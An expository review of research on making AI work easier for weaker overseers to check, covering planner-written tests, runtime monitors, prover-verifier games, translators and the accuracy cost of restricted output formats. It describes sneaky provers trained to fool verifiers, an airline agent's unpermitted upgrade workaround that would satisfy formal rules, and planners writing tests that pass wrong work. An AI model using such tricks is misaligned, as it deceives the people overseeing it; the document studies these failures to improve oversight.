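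Zhu and Wang tested the mechanism on 48 pairs of constructed cases, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable change of plan. It blocked all the unacceptable changes and allowed all the acceptable ones. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 unacceptable changes reach a forbidden state. A stricter method that checked whole sequences of actions prevented every forbidden state but still allowed 11 unacceptable changes, five of which had expanded their resources. No live model proposed any of the subgoals, and the researchers wrote every case in the contract's own vocabulary. The results therefore support the mechanism's logic and code, but not the assumption that people can write adequate contracts for real tasks.

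### Tests that miss the point

A planner that writes its own tests can write bad ones. In the vaccine example, it could replace the second test with `assert outputs['doses'] > 240`, which an order of 252 would pass. It could also build the mistaken 5% margin into the test. VeryTrace has the same risk if its translator reads the solution before writing the goals. The planner could make either mistake without intending to deceive. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) raises the same problem for software repairs, where a patch may pass the test that came with a bug report without fixing the bug.

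This seems to happen often on hard problems. In VeriMAP's results, planner-written tests wrongly passed work in 55.4% of olympiad cases. Xu and colleagues don't specify what this is a percentage of, but it appears to be all tasks. On the harder programs, for instance, the generic check's wrong acceptances (71.62%) and the correct answers (28.38%) add up to exactly 100%. If so, about 96% of VeriMAP's olympiad answers passed the tests, and only about 42% of those were correct. This is partly because the system retries work that fails, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly ones that passed, but those are still the answers an overseer would receive.

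It is easy to test whether an olympiad answer is a whole number, but testing whether it is correct may require solving the problem again. Programs are easier to test because one can run them on examples. For programs, the planner's tests wrongly passed work in 23.0% of cases and wrongly failed it in 21.6%. If these percentages are shares of all cases, the tests rejected more than half of the correct programs.

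Training could make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on 300 pairs of plans, treating plans whose results had passed verification as the better examples. This method rewards the planner for writing easier tests as well as for planning well, because both raise its pass rate. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.9% on the olympiad problems, fell from 78.2% to 64.8% on the news questions, and fell slightly on the other three benchmarks. The researchers did not report whether the tests had become easier.

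### Taking the test out of the planner's hands

One remedy is for someone other than the planner to write the tests, preferably before seeing the plan. They also need to know what to look for. VeriMAP's generic check didn't use the planner's tests, yet it apparently accepted every wrong answer on the harder programs.

Human review helps, but reviewed rules can still allow actions that the policy doesn't permit. In one airline task, a customer asked an agent without safeguards to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellations because the agent had not checked whether the passenger had flown. But Soteria's two formal rules on cancellation accept any reservation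 that a lookup shows to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that nobody had flown would satisfy both rules.

Zhu and Wang propose a second remedy, in which the person in charge reads and approves one contract instead of a test for every subtask. The planner can make later conditions stricter but not looser. This depends heavily on that one reading, because if the person approves "production responds" as the condition for the whole task, the program will accept subgoals that require nothing more.

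It also helps to check the final state of the world, such as the airline's database, instead of the agent's record. An easy test written by the planner can't change what is in the database. But in Zhu and Wang's experiment, a check of the final state detected 33 violations only after they had happened. Such a check can also miss a violation if the agent broke a rule on the way to the right result. The airline benchmark gave full credit to the agent that used the upgrade, because the customer's reservations ended up cancelled as expected. A final check is a poor substitute for a monitor when actions are hard to reverse, though it can catch failures that the monitor's rules don't mention.

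### Keeping the tests and dropping the plan

A system can also avoid planner-written tests by having no planner. Afoud and Wu tried this in a pilot study with five questions, each requiring four facts to be combined from a set of 20 paragraphs. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for every role. In the version without a planner, a program derived the completion condition from the form of the question, so the answer to a question beginning with "Who" had to be a person or an organization. Other fixed checks rejected empty answers and tool errors.

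This version answered correctly in eight of ten attempts and declined to answer in the other two. With a planner added, the score fell to one in ten. Versions with no checks never answered correctly. When a judging model reviewed the plans before use, it rejected all five, and the system went back to working without a plan.

Afoud and Wu suggest two reasons why the plans did harm. The model had 12 steps per question, so a plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, just enough to search, read and answer. An early mistake also spread to the later subtasks, even though each result passed its own checks.

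The sample is tiny, with ten attempts made up of two passes over the same five questions. The researchers say the second pass reproduced the first exactly, which is hard to reconcile with a score of one in ten. The versions with checks also had other controls, such as one that stopped the model from repeating a search, so the study can't show that the checks caused the improvement over having no checks. This doesn't affect the comparison between planning and not planning, because both versions had the same controls.

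The Soteria results suggest the opposite for a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under AgentSpec, a monitor that uses no plan. The advantage is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 50.8% under Soteria and 48.0% under AgentSpec over five runs with fewer planning retries, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two systems also use different monitors, and no ablation tests Soteria's monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much planning contributes.

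## Training models to write work a weaker checker can follow

Designers chose the formats in the previous sections based on their own ideas about what makes work easy to check. A developer can instead measure what helps checkers and train a model to produce more of it. The model may then start using a recognizable format that nobody specified.

### Learning from repairs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, took this approach with computer programs. GPT-4 wrote a program for a competition problem, and then split it into functions that each did one subtask. Programmers tried to repair the split programs, and the researchers measured how much each way of splitting had helped. They called this measure assistive value:

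η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aᵗ) dt

Here A is the split program, Aᵗ is the version the programmer has after t minutes, and eval is the share of tests that this version passes. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and the programmer has 30 minutes. If she fixes it completely after 10 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 20 minutes, the value is 18, and if she makes no progress, it is 12. An automatic check confirmed that splitting had not changed a program's output on the tests, so every version of a program started with the same score.

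After each repair, the programmer also wrote a comment on how the split had helped or hindered. The researchers picked five pairs of examples in which one split had clearly helped more than the other, and the comments explained why. They put these examples into prompts for GPT-4, which criticized a draft split, revised it, and ranked the revised candidates. They did not change the model's weights.

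The study took 177 hours and involved 30 programmers. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists, and the other 19 could rarely solve hard practice problems. They worked on 30 problems that GPT-4's program had failed to solve:

| Programs fully repaired | Original program | Learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts with a split program did about as well as experts without one. Splitting cut the time non-experts took to get the programs passing 68% of their tests on average from 40 minutes to 12. Splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes.

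Every program in the study was faulty, and the programmers' job was to fix it, so the results show that splitting a program well helps people repair it. But an overseer usually has to decide first whether the work needs repair, and a tidy set of functions might make a faulty program look more trustworthy. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

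GPT-3.5 also judged whether GPT-4's programs were correct. On one benchmark, splitting the programs led GPT-3.5 to accept fewer incorrect ones, and its accuracy rose from 6.1% to 22.4%. It was still a poor judge. GPT-4 solved only 18.3% of the benchmark's problems, so a checker that rejected every program would presumably have been much more accurate.

### Guessing which split will help

Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that moved every loop and every if-statement into its own function. On one benchmark, the resulting programs averaged 4.5 functions, compared with 3.1 for the learned method. The rule also produced the simplest functions by a standard measure of code complexity. But it did not help people much, perhaps because it splits a program wherever the code branches, even if the resulting piece has no purpose that somebody could check.

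The learned splits followed the logic of the problem more closely. In one program, the model put two special cases into the functions `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. In another, the function `toggle_doors` relied on `toggle_single_door`. The names alone showed that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affect one another.

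The researchers also showed programmers two splits of the same program and asked which would help more with repairs. The majority vote of three programmers matched the measured assistive value only 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Choosing the split with the lower complexity score did no better (48.4%). GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them, so the splits did differ in predictable ways.

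This result casts doubt on formats designed by intuition, which include nearly all those in the previous sections. Researchers usually tested them by whether a model's answers improved or a program caught more errors, and seldom by whether people became better at judging the work. Intuition may still help in choosing a format. Deciding between two reasonable splits is harder than deciding whether a paragraph or a table of inputs is easier to check, and the people in this test had not tried to repair the programs they were comparing. But a designer's sense that a format is clear is weak evidence that it will help anyone else, and a short trial with real checkers would be better.

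### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Measuring assistive value takes many hours of skilled work. A prover-verifier game avoids this by training a model, the prover, against a weaker model, the verifier, which stands in for the human checker. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier estimates how likely each is to be correct. Anil and colleagues introduced a version for yes-or-no questions in 2021. Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to grade-school mathematics, using two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

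Each round of training has three steps:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers. Some are right and some are wrong.
2. The verifier trains to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from this round and earlier rounds.
3. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

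Both models return to their original state before the next round, so only the verifier's training examples change. Those examples now include the tricks that fooled the last verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the sneaky prover's tricks developed. In the example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Redoing the arithmetic would catch only the first mistake, because the second was to use the father's multiple for Shawna.

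The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A correct solution from the helpful prover therefore earns −1 if it is less convincing than average, while a wrong one that is barely more convincing than average loses almost nothing. Kirchner's team tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers' solutions became so different in style that a tiny model could tell them apart, and the team suspects that the verifier was learning to recognize style instead of errors. Under the reward they preferred, the two styles became almost indistinguishable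 in later rounds.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover learned to write nonsense. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began by repeatedly promising to define some useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to follow. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute worked. Kirchner's team could not rule out that better training settings would make the other sizes work, but a developer can't assume that every weak model can stand in for a person.

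### Testing the solutions on people

The verifier is a useful stand-in for people only if solutions it can check are also easier for people to check. To test this, Kirchner's team asked 75 people to judge solutions from several stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. They collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, the team had also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, partly because it solved each problem in several ways. They eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those from the model before training. They struggled most on problems the prover often got wrong, which is where an overseer is most needed.

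People became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, even though the prover solved many more problems. Nobody had given the prover a format, but its solutions had become more regular. By round 5, it introduced each quantity, restated the given information about it, and then did one calculation.

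The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting the flaws in later rounds, which would suggest that whatever fools the small verifier also fools people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month and may simply have become tired or careless.

The main study also measured only quick judgments. Someone with ten minutes could probably work out most grade-school problems without reading the solution, so the study used a time limit to make an easy task resemble one beyond the overseer's ability. The limit may also have favoured short, plain solutions over ones that give a patient checker more detail to examine.

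### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, at about 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee. OpenAI reported that the game achieved half the improvement of ordinary training, which implies that both provers started at around 40%. The accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax. It is separate from the performance lost by forcing a model to answer in a prescribed format, because the prover in this game could write in any format.

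Kirchner's team thought their estimate might be too pessimistic. The prover had to find the answer and present it in the same text, so making the text easier to check could make the answer harder to find. People often solve a problem in messy notes and write a clean version afterwards. The team suggested that one model could similarly solve the problem and a second could make its notes legible.

Wen and colleagues had seen a small version of the same problem. GPT-4's programs passed 41.5% of tests on average when it wrote them in the usual way, but 37.4% when it had to write them already split into functions. This was one reason the researchers let it write the program first and split it afterwards.

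### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee turned the suggestion into what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator presents the solver's answer as convincingly as it can. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. For a problem x, let s be the solver's solution and y the correct answer. The faithful translation is τ(s), and the sneaky one is τ′(s, y). As before, v(x, z) is the verifier's verdict on a solution z, and c(x, z) is 1 if the answer in z is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let f(s, z) be 1 if z keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it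 does not. The payoffs, averaged over problems, are:

- Verifier: −½ [ l(v(x, τ(s)), c(x, τ(s))) + l(v(x, τ′(s, y)), c(x, τ′(s, y))) ]
- Translator: ½ [ r(v(x, τ(s)), f(s, τ(s))) + r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), 1 − c(x, τ′(s, y))) ]

The function l penalizes wrong verdicts and is zero only when the verdict equals the correctness. Under the reward function r, a translation that does its role's job always earns more than one that does not, and among translations that do the job, the more convincing one earns more.

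The main change from the ordinary game is the f in the translator's payoff, which means the faithful translator only has to agree with the solver, whereas Kirchner's helpful prover had to be correct. The translator can no longer lose accuracy by changing the answer to convince the verifier, because changing it always lowers its reward.

### The equilibrium theorem

Kim and Lee analyze this game when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. They prove that the three players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete (it accepts every correct translation) and sound (it would reject any incorrect solution).

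One direction is straightforward. A complete and sound verifier makes no mistakes on the translations it sees, so it can't improve. Faithful translations of right answers already earn the highest possible reward, and no translator can do better with a wrong answer, because the verifier rejects every translation of one.

The other direction goes as follows:

1. The verifier could choose to be a perfect classifier and pay no penalty. At equilibrium, it must therefore pay no penalty.
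2. If it doubted a correct faithful translation, it would pay a penalty. It must therefore be complete.
3. If it gave any credit to some wrong solution, even one that nobody had written yet, the sneaky translator could earn more by writing it. The players would not be in equilibrium, so the verifier must be sound.
4. If the faithful translator ever changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by keeping it. It must therefore be faithful.

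The first step assumes a perfect classifier, which can tell every right answer from every wrong one. An overseer who could do that would have little need for a translation. The theorem describes the ideal outcome of the game but doesn't show that a weak verifier can reach it or that training will produce it. Kirchner's team proved a similar theorem for the ordinary game and noted that real language models don't meet its assumptions.

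The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice also differs from the one in the theorem. They took the verifier's scores for four translations of the same solution and rescaled them to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A translation earns −2 if it fails at its role or if its score is no better than average. A sneaky translation that does its job and scores above average earns its score. For the faithful translator, an above-average score counts as a reward if the solver was right and as a penalty if the solver was wrong. Here are four faithful translations that all keep the solver's answer:

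| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.7 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.1 | −2 | −2 |

In the theorem's game, the faithful translator gains by making even a wrong answer convincing. The penalties in the last column discourage it from making a wrong answer very convincing, but they don't encourage it to make the error easy to see, because the least convincing translations earn the least. An overseer would want −1.1 to earn the most when the solver was wrong.

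### What the translations kept and lost

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and an even smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as the verifier. They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

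The translator lost almost no accuracy, and its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. But its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a large loss would have been surprising. The accuracy figures show that separating the two jobs avoids the tax, but not that the translations are easier to check, which was the reason for accepting the tax.

The evidence for that is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, so the verifier had become harder to fool. The faithful translations also became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test these translations on people.

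One of the paper's examples raises doubt about whether this training makes solutions easier to follow. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42, and answers 168. The faithful translator's version from round 8 calculates 126 but then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version also calculates 126 and gives that as the answer. An overseer who compared the two translations would find that the wrong answer follows more naturally from the steps above it. One example can't show how common this is, but one might expect it when the reward depends on the verifier's score and the final answer. If the verifier can do the addition itself, or has learned what right answers look like, leaving the step out doesn't lower the translator's reward.

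The 22.3% for the ordinary game probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee's version of that game had no separate space for reasoning, so the prover had to find the answer while writing the proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Their own system could draw on the solver's full solution, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a second objective from that of working the problem out beforehand. A fairer baseline would let the ordinary prover reason privately first. The ordinary game also stopped after four rounds, while the decoupled one ran for eight.

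### What a translation proves about the reasoning

Like a decorative step, a translated solution may not reflect how the solver found the answer. For example, a translator could justify the clinic's 253 doses by dividing by 0.95 even if the solver had instead added a margin that happened to give the right number.

Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their reward compares only the final answers, so "faithful" means faithful to the answer. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from letting somebody verify its solution, and they consider verification more important when the stakes are high. That is reasonable when the overseer can check everything that matters about the result, but less reassuring when she suspects the model is concealing a reason for its answer.

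Kirchner's team warned that training a model's reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions. Using a separate translator has an advantage for an overseer who distrusts the solver, because the solver doesn't need this training and a monitor can still examine its original reasoning.

The original reasoning may be incomplete, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that leaves out information needed to predict a model's behaviour from reasoning that includes it in a form others can't easily understand. The paper trains models to include more of this information and leaves legibility for further work. A translator might help with reasoning that is hard to understand, but it has no access to what the solver left out.

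### Evidence from stronger models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either game on stronger models. Current models solve nearly all grade-school problems, so the tax may have disappeared on those, and it could be larger or smaller on harder ones. Some recent studies address parts of this question.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could use the reasoning of 12 open models. They cut off correct solutions at many points, had a weak model continue from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, at 70%, and its reasoning ranked first. Ordinary training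 therefore seems to push models towards reasoning that others can't easily use, but a capable model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

In the same study, weak models judged whether whole solutions were correct. In mathematics, they raised fewer false alarms about models whose reasoning had been more useful. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Small models can check a line of algebra, but even a clearly written solution may rely on chemistry they don't know. The study covered only 12 models, none trained for legibility, so it can't show that making reasoning more useful would make it easier to check.

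In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure as a reward. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point, gave it to a 3-billion-parameter model to finish, and rewarded the larger model if the smaller one got the right answer. On a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 77.0%, compared with 76.2% when trained on correct answers alone. It also did slightly better on three other mathematics benchmarks, so training for a weaker reader doesn't always reduce accuracy.

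But finishing a solution is different from checking one. The smaller model never had to reject a solution, and the training included no sneaky role that would have taught it to. A model could do well under this reward by stating its answer early and clearly, which would help only a reader who trusts it.

Models can also learn from human examples what form their work should take. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs while a second model learned to tell its fixes from those of human programmers. A fix that failed its tests earned zero reward. Any other fix earned the second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed about as small as human ones. A model trained only to pass the tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to. Small fixes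 give a reviewer much less to read, but Damani and colleagues did not test whether reviewers judge them more accurately. The method also needs human examples, which will be scarce for tasks that people can't do.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested newer models without training them for the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds before deciding whether to accept each answer. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when the prompt also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence.

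These rates are encouraging, but prompting is a weak attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses a similar exchange, cautions that formal completeness and soundness don't hold for untrained language models, since the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss a valid objection. Kirchner's sneaky provers had thousands of training steps to find one verifier's weaknesses. Some still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of their compute after several rounds of the game. Verifiers ten times larger withstood every attack the team tried after the first round, though the team said its set of attacks was far from complete.

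## What a restricted format costs in expressiveness and accuracy

A format restriction can lose a correct answer in two ways. Sometimes the format can't express the answer. For example, a planner that could only divide, round up and multiply couldn't calculate the price of a vaccine order with a bulk discount. At other times the format can express the answer, but the model fails to find it while also filling in the fields. A designer can always make a format more expressive, but this makes the subtasks harder for the overseer to check. It is hard to establish how often the second problem occurs, and researchers have disagreed about it since 2024.

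### More solutions and more mistakes

If the format also allowed addition and subtraction, the planner could price the discounted order of 253 doses, in which each dose after the first 200 costs £16 instead of £18:

| Subtask | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Doses above 200 | 253 − 200 | 53 |
| Cost of the first 200 | 200 × 18 | £3,600 |
| Cost of the rest | 53 × 16 | £848 |
| Total | 3,600 + 848 | £4,448 |

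The same steps would give the wrong total for an order of 150 doses. "Doses above 200" would be −50, and the total would be £2,800 instead of £2,700. The planner could not have made this mistake in the original format, which had no subtraction. A designer could add an operation that takes the smaller of two numbers, so that the planner could write a method that works for any order, but the overseer would then have to understand that operation too. A free-prose field would allow any solution that can be put into words, but also any mistake. VeryTrace's direct-deduction rule is close to this.

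The additions worth making depend on the work. A clinic that always buys from one price list needs very few operations, but one that often has to work out how many doses it can afford needs a division that Perrier's rules forbid.

A format can also change a model's answers without forbidding any of them. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) posed questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", and compared replies in prose with replies in a data format. The average surprisal of the answers, which measures how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in the data format, so the typical answer became about 16% more common. Considered individually, only six models changed clearly, all towards the most common answers. A planner that favours the usual way to split a task could miss a better one, though naming trees is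 very different from planning.

### Formats with no room to reason

Some subtasks permit only a short list of answers, such as yes and no. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, proved that a restriction of this kind limits what a language model can compute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers.
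2. However long the input is, one pass performs only a limited number of operations in sequence. A circuit of fixed depth can do the same work.
3. A finite list of answers has a longest entry, so the model finishes after at most a fixed number of passes.
4. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore do the whole calculation.

These circuits have gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and the problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰. Deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from s to t seems to lie outside TC⁰. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. Unless TC⁰ and NL are the same, which most computer scientists doubt, no transformer that must reply with only yes or no can solve it correctly for maps of every size.

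With room to write, a transformer can list the junctions it can reach after one street, then after two, and so on. Building on earlier work, Banerjee and colleagues showed that for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a transformer that simulates its steps by writing one token for each. Their remedy is therefore to extend the format. If G is the grammar of permitted answers, the new grammar is

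Gₐ → R G

where R is a stretch of reasoning of any length. The final answer still has to fit G, but the model can work towards it first.

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on a map with ten junctions. It also covers only finite sets of outputs, so it doesn't apply to formats that allow any number of steps, as most trace formats do. Capping the length of a trace, however, makes the set of outputs finite. Splitting the task can make up for this limit if the number of subtasks isn't capped, because a planner can ask one short question for each street.

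A format that leaves no room for reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection. The model solved 56.3% when it could reason in prose, but 17.0% when its reply could contain only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field before the answer field raised the score to 58.7%.

### How constrained decoding works

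An instruction to use a format leaves the model free to ignore it. Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the format permits next and blocks the rest. If p(xₜ | x<ₜ) is the model's probability for the token xₜ after the text so far, the new probability is

p_C(xₜ | x<ₜ) = p(xₜ | x<ₜ) · 1[xₜ is permitted] / Zₜ

The bracket equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose a field for the number of doses must hold a whole number, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to "about", 30% to "253" and 20% to "252". Blocking "about" leaves Zₜ = 0.5, so "253" rises to 60% and "252" to 40%.

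Banerjee and colleagues built their remedy into a decoding method, also called CRANE. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, and the program then blocks tokens that don't fit the grammar until the model produces a closing marker. They tested it on word problems whose answers are formulas. In one, a man hires a vehicle, gets some hours free, and pays a different rate after the first paid hour. When the grammar constrained the whole output, a model wrote a valid formula that included a charge for the free hours. When the model wrote freely, its formula had a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote the correct formula.

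The results for three of the nine models they tested were:

| Correct formulas | Free, no reasoning | Constrained, no reasoning | Free, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When the models answered without reasoning, constrained decoding scored at least as high as free writing for eight of the nine models and one point lower for the other. Blocking tokens therefore did almost no harm here, and the models lost accuracy because they had no room to reason.

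### First measurements of the format tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic report that restricting a model's output format can reduce its accuracy. The study tested small models of that time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, mostly with JSON, a notation that puts named fields inside braces. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell, and stricter formats tended to lower it more.

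Part of the cause was the order of the fields. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field when its JSON setting was on, so it gave its answer before it started to reason. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on grade-school mathematics in prose and 23.4% with a specified schema, but about 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark had errors that stopped a program from reading them, so much of the drop may have come from formatting errors. The JSON setting helped on some classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label. Tam and colleagues suggest that it kept models from giving answers outside the list of labels.

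In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They define the format tax as accuracy in free prose minus accuracy in the required format. They tested six open models, with and without constrained decoding, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON and three other formats. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method, and rose significantly in four.

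Most of the loss came from the instruction. Asking for the format cost an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding took off another 1.6. The averages for some of the models, including closed ones, were:

| Model | Accuracy in free prose | Change with the instruction | Change with constrained decoding as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
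| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

On average, the instruction alone did not reduce the accuracy of the three newer closed models. GPT-5.4 nano did badly under constrained decoding in every format except JSON. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which a program that checks only the format would accept.

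The format seems to reduce accuracy by changing how much a model writes. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and models were most likely to go from a right answer to a wrong one when the format made their text much shorter or much longer. A required field can also prevent answers given with little reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the logic puzzles with little more than a guess when it could write freely, and a required reasoning field stopped this.

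Constrained decoding seems worthwhile for an overseer who rejects malformed work. It raised the open models' rate of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%. Their accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, but Lee and colleagues counted right answers even when the format was wrong, and an overseer's program might reject those.

### Opposite results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Fan tested some of the same questions with a much longer schema. It asks the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known values and name likely pitfalls. Each step then needs a description, an operation, its inputs, a result and a check. To separate the format from the extra work, the experiment included a prompt that requests the same content in prose. On the hard mathematics problems, the average scores were:

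| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in the tests Lee and colleagues ran for *The Format Tax*, mainly because Fan limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. Haiku reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its score rose to 84.0%. *The Format Tax* used the higher limit and a schema with only two fields, for reasoning and answer. When Fan tried a two-field schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free reasoning in the same set of runs.

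The two studies therefore agree about Haiku, which can reason inside a simple JSON format but fails when a long list of fields uses up its space. But the long schema is much closer to what an overseer would want, since it records the inputs, operation and result of every step. The finding that newer closed models perform no worse in a restricted format comes from schemas too simple to be much use for checking.

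Lack of space does not explain everything. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting draw on the same limited capacity, so a format does harm only when the task is already nearly too hard for the model. Formats made little difference to any of the models on grade-school mathematics. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free prose, so a designer can't tell from accuracy alone which model has capacity to spare. But on problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665.

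The result for Sonnet is also less reliable than it looks in the table. In two later runs with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores under other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the change to how the company served the model, and kept the original figure. If so, a developer who found a format safe one month could lose 30 percentage points the next without changing anything.

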